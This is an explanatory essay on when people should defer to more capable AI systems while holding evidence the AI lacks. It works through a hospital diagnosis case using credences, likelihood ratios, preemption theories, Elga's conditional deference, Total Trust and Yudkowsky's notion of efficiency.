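# When humans should defer to more capable AI systems while holding evidence the AI lacks

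## The question and the concepts it needs

Deference means adopting another's conclusion because it is theirs, rather than because one has checked the reasons for it. People routinely defer to doctors, lawyers and auditors, usually without following the reasons in detail. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked when people are right to do so. AI systems that outperform human experts on some kinds of question raise a new form of this problem. Such a system may reason about a question better than the person consulting it and still lack a fact that the person has. The person then has to decide whether to adopt, correct or set aside the system's conclusion.

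Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital with symptoms that several diseases could cause. An AI system reads her years of notes, laboratory results and scans, and reports a 90% probability that she has one particular disease. On past cases like hers, the system has been right more often than the doctor on duty. The doctor then examines her and sees a sign that nobody has recorded. The doctor knows from training that this sign is much less common in people with the disease than in people without it, and has to decide within the hour whether to start a treatment that carries its own risks.

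The record is shared evidence because both the AI and the doctor have used it. The sign is private evidence, meaning relevant information that the human has and that the AI's conclusion does not take into account. A real doctor might wonder whether the AI had picked up the sign from something in the record, but the case assumes that it had not.

The doctor could simply follow the AI, since its results are better than hers. Philosophers have argued that if an authority reliably outperforms you, you will be right more often by adopting its verdicts than by mixing in your own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out this track-record argument and then identifies a weakness in it. No authority is omniscient, and the users of a system that is nearly always right may come to assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. That assumption is false here, because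 the AI's 90% is the probability of the disease given the record alone. The doctor needs the probability given both the record and the sign, which will be very different if the sign is strong enough.

If she trusts her own overall impression of the patient instead, she takes the sign into account but loses the AI's better reading of everything else. Her one extra observation does not make her better than the AI at reading scans or laboratory results. When the sign is weak, this loss far outweighs what the sign adds.

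People seem drawn to splitting the difference between their own estimate and an AI's. In an online experiment in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants predicted the demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own figure with the algorithm's at a constant weight, whether or not they knew something valuable that the algorithm lacked. As a result, they relied on the algorithm too much when their information was good and too little when it was not, which raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. An average also always falls between the two estimates, even when the evidence supports a figure outside that range. Suppose the sign had counted in favour of the disease, and the doctor, who reads records less well, had estimated 70% on her own. The average would be 80%, but a sign that favours the disease should raise the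 AI's estimate above 90%.

Any of these policies may happen to give the right answer for a particular patient, but none of them uses the strength of the sign. To use it, the doctor needs some concepts from probability theory.

### Credence, odds, likelihood ratio and calibration

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who expects rain tomorrow, but would not be very surprised by a dry day, might have a credence of 70% in rain. Credences are more useful than plain belief or disbelief because they can change by small amounts. The doctor can treat the AI's 90% as a credence, whether or not an AI literally believes anything.

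A credence can also be expressed as odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A credence of 75% in rain corresponds to odds of 0.75/0.25, or 3 to 1. An even chance is 1 to 1, and the AI's 90% is 9 to 1. Odds make differences near 0% and 100% easier to see than percentages do. Going from 50% to 59% multiplies the odds by about 1.4, while going from 90% to 99%, also a rise of nine percentage points, multiplies them by 11.

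The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose a colleague's car stands in the car park on 80% of the days when she is at work, and on 20% of the days when she is not, because her husband sometimes borrows it. The car then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4, in favour of her being in. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a credence in the light of evidence, turns this into a multiplication:

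odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

If the odds that she was present were even beforehand, seeing the car raises them to 4 to 1, a credence of 80%. An empty parking space has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.8, or one quarter, and lowers the credence from 50% to 20%. Evidence with a ratio of 1, however striking, leaves the credence unchanged.

A sign that appears in 5% of patients with a disease and 1% of patients without it has a likelihood ratio of 5, so it counts in favour of the disease. Someone who considered only the patients with the disease might take the sign as evidence against it, because 95% of them lack it. The doctor in the clinical case therefore has to consider both groups before she adjusts the AI's odds of 9 to 1, and how far those odds should fall depends on the resulting ratio.

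Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 90% to a hundred claims and about ninety turn out true, she is well calibrated at that level; if only seventy do, she is overconfident. This matters to anyone who plans to use an AI's probability as a starting point. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), published in Telling the Future and written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, lists overconfidence among the faults that AI forecasting agents still sometimes show, and adds that human forecasters share it.

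Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who announces "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Metaculus (2026), which runs a forecasting platform, therefore also scores AI systems on discrimination, which is how well they separate events that happen from those that don't.

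Even a perfectly calibrated AI's probability may need adjusting when the doctor has evidence the AI lacks. Suppose the AI in the hospital is perfectly calibrated, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability have the disease. The woman in the examination room is one of those patients, but she also shows the sign, and the share with the disease may be quite different among patients who received 90% and show the sign. A doctor can therefore move away from the AI's figure without thinking the AI made a mistake.

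### What "more capable" can mean

In the hospital, the AI counts as more capable than the doctor. "More capable" can refer to three different advantages, and an AI can have one without the others.

The AI may have more evidence than the doctor, because it has gone through every page of the record and she has had only ten minutes to read it. Philosophers call a source that one defers to for this reason a database expert. But the AI can have far more evidence than the doctor and still lack a fact that she has.

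The AI may also reason better than the doctor, so that it would reach a sounder judgement even if both had read the same pages. A source with this advantage is an analyst expert. The AI's skill cannot recover a sign that left no trace in the record, but it gives the doctor a reason to suspect that the AI would weigh the sign better than she does if it knew about it.

Finally, the AI may have a better record on this kind of question. The record alone does not show whether more evidence or better reasoning produced it. It is often the only advantage an outsider can verify, so arguments for deference tend to rely on it. But a record is an average over patients with and without unrecorded signs, and it may show very little about the few in whom such a sign was decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference appeals to a general superiority of this sort. It holds that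 people should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely than theirs to be true.

### Where AI now outperforms people

Until recently much of this was hypothetical. In February 2026 human forecasters on Metaculus were still ahead of AI models, and AI was projected to overtake the platform's professional forecasters only by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal forecasting cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. However, the cup's entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world, and its questions cover only about the next four months. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had already suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters,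 on the institute's own set of questions.

Much of the AI's advantage appears to come from gathering more evidence and doing more analysis. Telling the Future describes an agent that worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. Its writer estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take the writer a week. The same writer thinks AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, because language models lack the tacit sense of how things tend to go that people get from experience, but now believes this matters less in forecasting than it once seemed to. Agents still cannot access some web pages that a person can open. Hindustan Times points out that people can also gather information in the physical world, as the doctor can.

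The forecasting record also covers only one type of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* separates ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the essay. They have improved since, but as of the essay nobody had shown that their success on ordinary questions carries over to conditional ones. Someone who wants to know what a policy would do should therefore be careful about citing the Metaculus Cup.

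A study much closer to the clinical case, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026, found that a Microsoft tool that diagnoses step by step, as doctors do, was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). The comparison took place in a controlled simulation (International Business Times UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, 2026). The result is good evidence about skill in working from the information a case supplies, but poor evidence about what a doctor adds by looking at the patient, since a simulation has no patient in the room.

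The most dramatic example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a running column on mathematics and AI, describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role, though by his own account Claude eventually left him behind. On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute, in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), called the announcement historic and said it expected the path to a rigorous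 human understanding of the proof to be arduous.

Mathematics isolates the advantage in reasoning better than forecasting or medicine can. The problem had been public for more than 160 years, and no mathematician had a private observation that would have changed the answer. The proof therefore shows little about what to do when someone does have one. A computer could also check the result, but no comparable check exists for the doctor's 90%. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not generalise much beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding.

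### Believing a conclusion and acting on it

After the doctor has weighed the AI's figure and the sign and settled on a credence p that the patient has the disease, she still has to decide whether to treat. That decision also depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. If M is the harm of leaving the disease untreated and H is the harm of treating a patient who does not have it, treatment is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when the odds of disease, p/(1 − p), are higher than H/M.

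If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold is odds of 1 to 4, or 20%. The sign might then lower her credence far below 90% without changing what she ought to do. If instead the disease is mild and the operation drastic, so that needless treatment is nineteen times as bad as a missed case, the threshold rises to 95%. She should then hold off even if she has seen no sign and fully accepts the AI's 90%.

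An override, a human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation, is a poor guide to what the human believes, because a recommendation combines a probability with a weighting of the harms. A doctor can accept the AI's probability but reject its recommendation to treat because she weighs the harms differently. She can also doubt the probability but follow the recommendation, because treatment is still the better choice by her own estimate. If there is time, she can instead repeat the examination, ask a colleague, or add the sign the AI lacked to the record and run the system again.

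Hospitals, courts and companies can regulate what people do with an AI's output much more easily than what they think of it. A rule that doctors must act on the AI's figure may be good or bad, depending on how often doctors who depart from that figure turn out to be right. Either way, the rule secures only compliance, since a doctor can follow it without changing the credence she formed from the sign.

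## What it means to defer

The doctor has the AI's estimate of a 90% chance that the patient has the disease, the record the AI read, and the sign it never saw. The estimate gives her a strong reason to think the disease is present, but philosophers disagree about what should happen to the reasons she already had. On the total evidence view, she should weigh an authority's conclusion as one strong reason alongside everything else she knows. On the preemption view, the conclusion replaces her own reasons.

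Preemption began in political philosophy, where Joseph Raz used it to explain the authority of law. Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief in a 2012 book, defining a preemptive reason as "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". The subject can still remember the reasons that were replaced. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) illustrates this with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops because the light is red. She still knows that she is in a hurry and that a fine would be expensive, but neither fact is part of her reason for stopping. Likewise, a doctor who treats the AI as an authority may remember that one laboratory value looked odd to her, but she can't use it to adjust the 90%.

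### The track-record argument

Lackey, who rejects preemption, takes its most powerful support to be an argument of Raz's about mistakes. It runs as follows.

1. There is a range of questions on which the authority makes fewer mistakes than you do.
2. Suppose that you don't simply adopt its verdicts. You make up your own mind first, and where you disagree with the authority you give its verdict some extra weight. Sometimes the extra weight changes your mind and sometimes it doesn't.
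3. Where you end up on the authority's side, you make mistakes at the authority's rate.
4. Where you still end up against it, you make mistakes at your own, higher rate.
5. So you match the authority's rate only if you side with it every time.

Zagzebski supports the argument with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and subjects predict the next flash. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, as if to match the pattern, and so are right only about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). A person who usually sides with an authority but sometimes with herself seems to make the same mistake.

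Another worry is that someone who weighs an expert's opinion against her own may lack the judgement to do it well. Lackey describes someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexist remarks and has a colleague who is good at it. If she weighs the colleague's opinion against her own impressions, she relies on the same poor judgement that gave her reason to consult the colleague.

The weak point is step 4. The cases in which you overrule an authority are not a random sample, and you may be unusually reliable in them. Suppose an AI gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, and a doctor working alone gets 25 wrong. She follows the AI in 94 cases and overrules it in 6, in which she has seen something missing from the patient's record. If she is right in 4 of those 6, the number of mistakes falls from 10 to 8, even though she is much less accurate than the AI overall. If she is right in only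 2, it rises to 12. Overruling the AI reduces mistakes only if she is right more than half the time when she does so, and her overall accuracy doesn't determine whether she is.

Raz excludes such cases by assuming that "there is no other relevant information available", and on that assumption there is no reason to hold out. Likewise, always choosing green is the best policy for a rat that knows only how often each light flashes, but a person who could hear a switch click before each red flash would do better. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the AI's reading of the record, but it doesn't show that a doctor who has seen the sign should defer.

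### Objections to preemption

Zagzebski allows two grounds for treating someone as an authority. You may judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out yourself, or that the beliefs you take from them are more likely to survive your own careful reflection. Lackey objects that a person raised among white supremacists could sincerely judge that the group's beliefs are more likely to survive her reflection, because the group has shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Preemption would then make her deference to the group rational.

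Lackey's other objection concerns absurd testimony. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. She has a lot of evidence against this, but if his word has replaced all her evidence on the topic, she has no grounds left for rejecting his claim.

Zagzebski answers that a person can stop judging someone to be an authority when he says something outrageous. Grundmann, who also defends preemption, thinks in *Preemptive Authority* that this answer fails, because a person can't overturn an authority using reasons that the authority has already stripped of their weight. He replies that an authority replaces only the reasons that belong to its own domain, so the layperson can still reject a verdict on other grounds. He adds that a claim can seem obviously false to a layperson and still be true. For example, if a rope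 tied tightly around the equator were lengthened by 12 metres, most people would expect the gap between rope and ground to stay close to zero, but it would be 1.9 metres all the way round.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, is less willing to defer to experts. If his weather forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. Nobody needs meteorology to reject that forecast, so Grundmann could perhaps reject it too. The two positions differ when an AI's diagnosis looks absurd only to someone using medical reasoning. A doctor who rejects every such diagnosis will sometimes overrule the AI when it is right, but she has no protection against a malfunction unless she can reject some of them.

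Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) that preemption gives especially problematic results when a person and an authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons. Suppose the doctor had reached 95% before she saw the AI's 90%. It seems odd that she should have to discard her reasons and become less confident because a better judge agrees with her. Whether it is odd depends on where her 95% came from. If she got it from the record, the AI has read the same pages and judged them better, so she should lower her confidence. If part of it came from something that only she saw, the right probability may well be higher than both figures. Jäger would rather have authorities help people see how their own reasons fit together, which improves their understanding of the topic. Preemption does little for someone who wants to understand a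 disease as well as know whether a patient has it.

A related objection, which Lange credits to Katherine Dormandy as well as Jäger, is that preemption separates people from the grounds for their own beliefs. If a doctor replaced her reasons with the AI's word, her belief would no longer be based on anything she knows about the patient.

### Preemption as a defeated inference

Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, defend a more limited view that meets several of these objections. They explain preemption through undercutting defeat. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that some evidence doesn't support a conclusion in the way it seemed to. Grundmann's example is a man who sees what look like red widgets and is then told that a red light is shining on them. The widgets still look red to him, but he can no longer tell their colour by looking, however carefully he looks.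 If he later learned that his informant had lied about the light, he could rely on his eyes again.

On this account, learning what an authority believes gives a layperson reason both to believe it and to think that the authority has already evaluated her evidence better than she could. She should therefore stop relying on that evidence directly. It stays in her mind, as the red impressions do, and she can use it again if the authority turns out to be unreliable. This partly answers Dormandy.

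Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, reconstructs their argument in steps, which can be applied to the hospital case. Suppose the doctor accepts the AI's 90% but then raises it even slightly, say to 92%, because of an abnormal blood test that the AI has already read. She has reason to believe that the AI is better than she is at judging this test alongside everything else in the record. So she has reason to believe that 90% is more accurate than 92%, and it would be irrational for her to hold the 92%. Grundmann suggests that she may have counted the blood test twice, misjudged its weight, or used something that an expert would know to be irrelevant.

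In later work, Lackey replied that the layperson could weigh all her evidence and still reach the authority's figure, if she gave the authority enough weight. Hexsel answers that evidence that never changes her credence has no weight. Both points seem right, and together they bring the two views closer. A doctor who weighs everything correctly will notice that the AI has already used the blood test, and won't count it again. For shared evidence that the AI has judged well, the total evidence view and preemption therefore lead to the same credence.

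Lackey also proposed following the authority unless you are sure it is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, points out that laypeople are often sure but mistaken, sometimes because they know too little to have doubts. This is a good objection to a doctor overriding the AI because she feels certain, but a much weaker one if she can name an observation the AI didn't have.

Limited preemption makes an explicit exception for a layperson who has evidence the authority lacks. As Hexsel states it, she should set aside her own evidence in favor of the authority's credence only if she has no reason to believe that the authority ignored that evidence. Grundmann requires that she have no reason to believe any of three things: that she holds relevant evidence the authority lacks, that the authority relied on considerations from outside its domain, or that the evidence allows more than one rational answer.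 He describes exceptions to these requirements as rather atypical.

Cases where the person deferring has evidence the expert lacks may be atypical for a pupil reading about Einstein, which is Grundmann's main example. An expert physicist has very probably considered whatever the pupil knows about time from everyday life. But an AI that reads hospital records can miss what a clinician knows, because every examination can turn up something that nobody has written down. The cases Grundmann treats as rare exceptions could come up several times a day on a hospital ward.

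Grundmann defines a domain by the methods an expert uses rather than the things the expert studies. An astronomer can predict the return of a comet much better than a layperson, but is no better at seeing that it has appeared. A patient in terrible pain can reject a scan-based verdict that she has no pain, because she can feel it and the physician can't. By the same reasoning, the AI has no authority over whether the sign is present, since the doctor has looked and the AI has not. But the AI might well be the better judge of what the sign implies about the disease.

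Both sides can agree that the sign should count, but they differ over shared evidence. If the doctor thinks the AI has misread the blood test, a total evidence theorist gives her opinion a little weight. A preemptionist gives it none unless the doctor has some independent reason to think the AI has gone wrong.

### Lange's account of deference to AI

These arguments concern human authorities, and AI systems may lack what the usual definitions require. On most accounts, testimony involves an intention to communicate, and deference means yielding to someone's belief. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current AI systems have neither intentions nor beliefs. Some philosophers respond by redefining the terms, as Rico Hauswald has done for epistemic authority. Bell prefers to keep the terms and treat an AI as if it were a human testifier wherever the two are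 alike in relevant respects, such as reliability. But this analogy makes it easy to overlook that a human consultant called to the bedside would probably have seen the sign.

Lange accepts that an AI can be an authority if it is much better placed than its users to reach the truth. He uses the name "AI Preemptionism" for the view that when such a system is reliably right, its output should replace the user's own reasons for and against a claim. He finds this view more tempting for AI than for people because some specialised systems don't tire, give more consistent results than people, and can improve much faster than human experts. He still rejects it because he thinks opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reached its output, strengthens the standard objections.

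Lange warned that users of a successful system may assume it has already considered their reasons. When its reasoning is hidden, they have little chance of discovering that it hasn't. A doctor, by contrast, can ask a colleague whether he noticed a particular clinical sign, and his hesitation may show that he missed it.

Lackey's worry about closed communities is also more serious with AI. People can sometimes recognise a bad authority by incoherence, obvious bias or disregard for the standards of the field. Lange argues that AI systems lack these markers and can also select much of what their users read, often without their noticing. Users might then judge an AI's reliability by standards they had partly absorbed from AI.

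Opacity also strengthens Dormandy's objection. An expert who explains her judgment gives people new reasons to replace the ones they give up, but a black-box model may return only a verdict. A doctor who deferred to it completely would have abandoned her own medical reasoning without learning which features of the case had affected the verdict.

These objections don't apply equally to the hospital case. The AI gives its diagnosis a probability of 90%, so it expresses some doubt. But the doctor can't tell from that number which findings produced it, or whether the sign would have changed it. This is a reason to check for omissions, but it doesn't yet show that she should trust the AI less about the record, which is a separate question about opacity.

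Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which an AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice, the user defers by default, but withholds or reconsiders deference in any of four conditions:

- **Domain mismatch.** The claim lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system. An AI tested on adults has reported on a child.
- **Reliability undermining.** There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, such as a run of false alarms from one scanner.
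- **Conflicting authority.** A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
- **Novel evidence.** The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. The sign is a clear case.

Lange calls this a total evidence view, but its structure is much closer to preemption with exceptions. When none of the listed conditions holds, the user simply defers, and her own reading of the blood test does not affect her conclusion. If it did, she would be weighing it in every case and would not need the list. The list also resembles Grundmann's, which likewise exempts evidence that the authority lacks and claims outside its domain. A run of errors would undermine any preemptionist's reason for recognising an authority. A strict preemptionist such as Zagzebski would object to the list, but Constantin and Grundmann could accept most of it.

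Lange says that a user with relevant reasons the AI may have missed can either prompt it for a new assessment or weigh those reasons against its conclusion. For the doctor, this is much better advice than withholding deference altogether, which would mean losing the AI's reading of the record. Withholding deference makes more sense when the AI has a history of errors, because then the 90% figure is in doubt.

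The condition on novel evidence also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. Nearly every doctor knows something about a patient that the AI plausibly did not consider, such as how firm his handshake was. If any such fact were sufficient reason not to defer, doctors would hardly ever defer. If only important facts are sufficient, doctors have to judge their importance before they can apply the rule, and the rule includes no method for doing so.

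Lange claims that users keep their skills under his account because they have to watch for exceptions. He says it also justifies human oversight on grounds of accuracy as well as morality, and makes it reasonable to distrust an unproven system. He concedes that few current systems would qualify for deference, since they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks, and some way for users to detect exceptions. For novel evidence, users would at least need to be able to find out what the AI has read.

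### Deference as a formula

Credences make it possible to state these ideas exactly. Let H be the claim that the patient has the disease, and A(H) the AI's credence in H. P stands for the doctor's credences, and the vertical bar means "supposing that". Simple deference is then

P(H | A(H) = x) = x

If the doctor supposes that the AI assigns the disease a 90% probability, she assigns it 90% too. Elga says that someone who follows this rule treats the source as an expert. The formula also avoids Bell's difficulty about belief and intention, since it requires only a probability from the AI.

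The same notation can express the acceptable part of preemption. If S is shared evidence, such as the blood test, then P(H | S and A(H) = x) is still x, because the AI's credence already reflects S. But if E is the sign, which only the doctor has seen, then P(H | E and A(H) = x) will usually differ from x. Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI gives each of 1,000 patients a 90% chance of having the disease, so 900 of them have it. If 5% of those 900 and half of the other 100 show the sign, then 45 of the 95 patients who show it have the disease, and the doctor's credence for a patient with the sign should be about 47%. Simple deference was correct before she examined the patient, but the formula no longer applies because she now has E as well.

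David Lewis dealt with the same problem in 1980, when he asked how people's credences should follow objective chances. Someone who knows a coin is fair should give heads a credence of 50%, and learning how earlier tosses came out shouldn't change that. But someone who has seen the coin land shouldn't stay at 50%. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible because it bears on the outcome directly, not just through the chance. If we put the AI's credence in the place of the chance, the blood test is admissible and the sign is inadmissible.

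Ned Hall's 2004 distinction between database experts and analyst experts explains when simple or conditional deference makes sense. Simple deference suits a source that knows everything you know and more, and judges its information well. If an analyst expert lacks some of your evidence, E, it makes sense to adopt its credence in a hypothesis H on the supposition that E is true, written A(H|E).

Elga applies the idea to a forecaster whose judgement he trusts completely. She gives rain a probability of 5%, but he has been secretly seeding the clouds. He shouldn't adopt her 5%, and he shouldn't ignore her either, because she knows far more than he does about the weather. He should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls this treating her as a guru. For the doctor, the rule is

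P(H | E and A(H|E) = x) = x

The doctor defers to what the AI would conclude if it knew about the sign. If that would be 40%, her credence should be 40%, even though the AI's actual estimate is 90%. She observes the sign herself but relies completely on the AI's judgement of what it means. If the AI is only a database expert, she has no special reason to defer in this way. She would do better to ask it for the relevant pages of the record and judge them together with the sign.

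Elga thinks very few sources deserve complete deference, even in this form. Some opinions are too strange to accept from anyone, and people can never be certain they have picked a good adviser. A doctor should therefore treat the conditional formula as an ideal case. With a real AI, she would also have to allow for faults in its judgement.

A source with poor judgement can still pass the conditional test. If E settles the question, as a definitive biopsy might, any coherent source will give the right answer once it knows E.

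### Letting the expert choose

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different account in response to a related weakness. It starts with modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the expert ones. An AI might be unsure in this way about its own reliability. Anyone who tries to copy all of a modest expert's credences runs into a contradiction. Once you suppose that certain credences are the expert's, you are certain of that fact but the expert isn't, so your credences don't match.

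A popular solution, similar in form to Elga's, is to adopt the opinions that the expert would have after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule allows deference to sources that are always misleading. Suppose an AI gives a 20% probability of disease whenever the patient has it and 80% whenever the patient doesn't. In their example, if such a source learns which credences are the expert's, it can infer which situation it is in and becomes certain of the truth. You would also become certain if you learned the same thing, so you count as deferring to the source, even though nobody should use its actual figures to decide on a treatment.

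They propose instead that you defer to an expert when you would rather let it make any decision for you, using its probabilities and your values, than make the decision with your own current probabilities. They compare this to giving someone power of attorney. It turns out to be equivalent to a condition on credences that they call Total Trust. For a single claim, the condition comes to a pair of inequalities, which must hold for every threshold t:

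P(H | A(H) ≥ t) ≥ t  and  P(H | A(H) ≤ t) ≤ t

If you learn only that the AI gives the disease a probability of at least 80%, you should too. The same applies to an upper limit, such as at most 30%. Full Total Trust extends this to the expert's estimate of any quantity, such as the number of days a patient will spend in hospital. The extension matters because Dorst and colleagues found a case in which someone satisfies the corresponding condition for every claim but would still expect to lose by letting the expert decide whether to take a particular bet.

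The link between deference and decisions is easiest to see in a choice about treatment. If treatment is worthwhile above a probability of 60%, the AI will treat exactly those patients to whom it assigns a higher probability. A doctor can leave the choice to the AI, without agreeing with each of its estimates, if she expects treatment to be worthwhile on average for the patients it puts above 60% and not for those it puts below. Dorst and colleagues also prove that Total Trust is equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than your own, on a broad class of reasonable measures of accuracy.

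*Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong that explains their work, shows how trusting someone differs from copying them. You start with a 40% credence in rain. Alice, a good forecaster, will announce 0%, 25%, 75% or 100%. If you learn only that her forecast is 75% or higher, your credence becomes 75%. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, yours becomes 70%, because you think she is a little overconfident at that level. Before hearing the forecast, you would rather let her bet for you than bet on your own 40%. But once you hear her say 75%, your 70% is a better basis for betting than her forecast, because it combines her forecast with what you know about her. So you can recognise that someone is a better judge of a question than you and still have something to add.

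Total Trust in its full form fails when the human has private evidence. The doctor is certain that the patient has the sign, and the AI is not, so she would never let it bet for her on whether the sign is there. She can still trust it about the disease alone. Suppose she has seen the sign but not yet the AI's figure, and has to choose between leaving the treatment decision to the AI and making it on her own reading of the case. She should leave it to the AI if the sign is weak evidence, because the AI's better reading of the record is then worth more than her extra observation, but decide for herself if the sign is strong evidence.

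Once she reads the 90%, she knows that the AI's credence is both at least 90% and at most 90%, so the two inequalities hold only if her own credence is exactly 90%. Given the sign, her credence is 47%, so they fail. If treatment is worthwhile only above 60%, the AI would treat but she should not. A weaker sign that lowered her credence to 88% would also break the condition, but this would matter only for treatments with a threshold between 88% and 90%.

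### Finding the AI's conditional credence

The doctor can use Total Trust to decide when to stop leaving the choice to the AI, but not to work out what to believe instead. Elga's formula gives her that answer if she knows A(H|E), the probability the AI would give H if it knew about the sign. But the screen shows only A(H), which could be 90% whether A(H|E) is high or low.

The simplest remedy is to tell the AI about the sign and read the new figure, though its answer may depend on how she describes it. Some systems accept only a fixed set of inputs and have no field for the sign. E stands for all the extra information she has, including how ill the patient looks, and she may be unable to put some of it into words.

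If she cannot ask the AI, she can estimate its answer. Under Elga's rule, her credence should be the average of the answers it might give, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks the sign is equally likely to bring the AI down to 60% or to 30%, her credence should be 45%. But she has to arrive at those two figures with her own understanding of the sign, even though she consulted the AI because it judges evidence better than she does. She also has to be right that the AI's 90% does not already reflect the sign. If the AI had inferred the sign from something in the record, A(H|E) would be close to 90%, and she would be counting the sign twice by coming down to 45%.

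## When greater capability is a reason to defer

Under Elga's rule, the doctor should adopt the credence the AI would have if it knew about the sign. The rule assumes that she has picked a source worth deferring to, and she picked this AI because it is more capable than she is. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom gives the same reason for his principle of epistemic deference, which is to defer to a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes the principle as a heuristic that applies whenever deferring is feasible.

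Bostrom was discussing what goals to give such a system. People's moral views are probably mistaken in places, and writing them directly into a superintelligence might make the mistakes permanent. He thought it would be better to specify the goal indirectly and let the superintelligence work out what the goal implies, which it would do better than we could.

The principle moves quickly from what a superintelligence believes to what people should believe. In practice people have an answer on a screen, to one question, from a system whose superiority somebody has to establish. Filling in the missing steps gives an argument with four premises:

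1. On this question, the AI is more reliable than we are.
2. What it tells us is its own best judgement.
3. We can know both of these things without first settling the question ourselves.
4. We hold nothing that would change its judgement.

If all four are true, we should adopt the AI's answer. The doctor's sign makes the last one false, but the others can be false even for someone who has no evidence the AI lacks. For example, a train passenger who accepts a diagnosis from a stranger, not knowing that the stranger is a leading oncologist, gets a good diagnosis but had no good reason to accept it.

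An AI can also be more reliable than its users and still often be wrong. If it picks the better of two policies 55% of the time and its users do so 51% of the time, they do slightly better by adopting its choice. But they should be only 55% confident that the choice is right, and they would probably gain more by looking for further evidence.

### Efficiency and universality

Superintelligence, as Bostrom describes it, would be more reliable than people on nearly every question, so nobody would have to check whether it was better on each one. The reliability of existing systems varies much more from question to question. Two writers on AI safety have tried to define exactly when a system would judge so well that people could add nothing to its answers.

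Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard is efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict the direction of its errors. In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence does not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, and its estimate might turn out to be 10% too high. But you should never expect that error in advance, because any reasoning that led you to expect it would also be available to the superintelligence, which would already have lowered its estimate.

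In symbols, let X be the true number, A(X) the AI's estimate, and I everything else you know. If E stands for the value you expect on average, efficiency requires

E(X | I and A(X) = a) = a

You can still have reason to defer to an AI whose estimate may be badly wrong, as long as you can't tell whether it is too high or too low. The hospital AI doesn't meet this condition for a doctor who has seen the sign, because she can predict that its 90% estimate is too high.

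The closest everyday example is the price of a heavily traded share. Prices sometimes fall sharply, so in a sense they were wrong beforehand, but nobody using public information can reliably predict 10% changes over the next month. This is because anyone who spots a predictable error can make money by trading on it, and the trading removes the error. Companies themselves are not efficient, because investors can see a company's mistake without having any way to profit from correcting it. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years.

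Training can remove predictable errors from an AI's forecasts, much as traders remove them from market prices. If developers score the forecasts against outcomes, consistently overestimating lowers the system's score, and training tends to correct the overestimation. Predictable errors may survive if nobody can score the answers.

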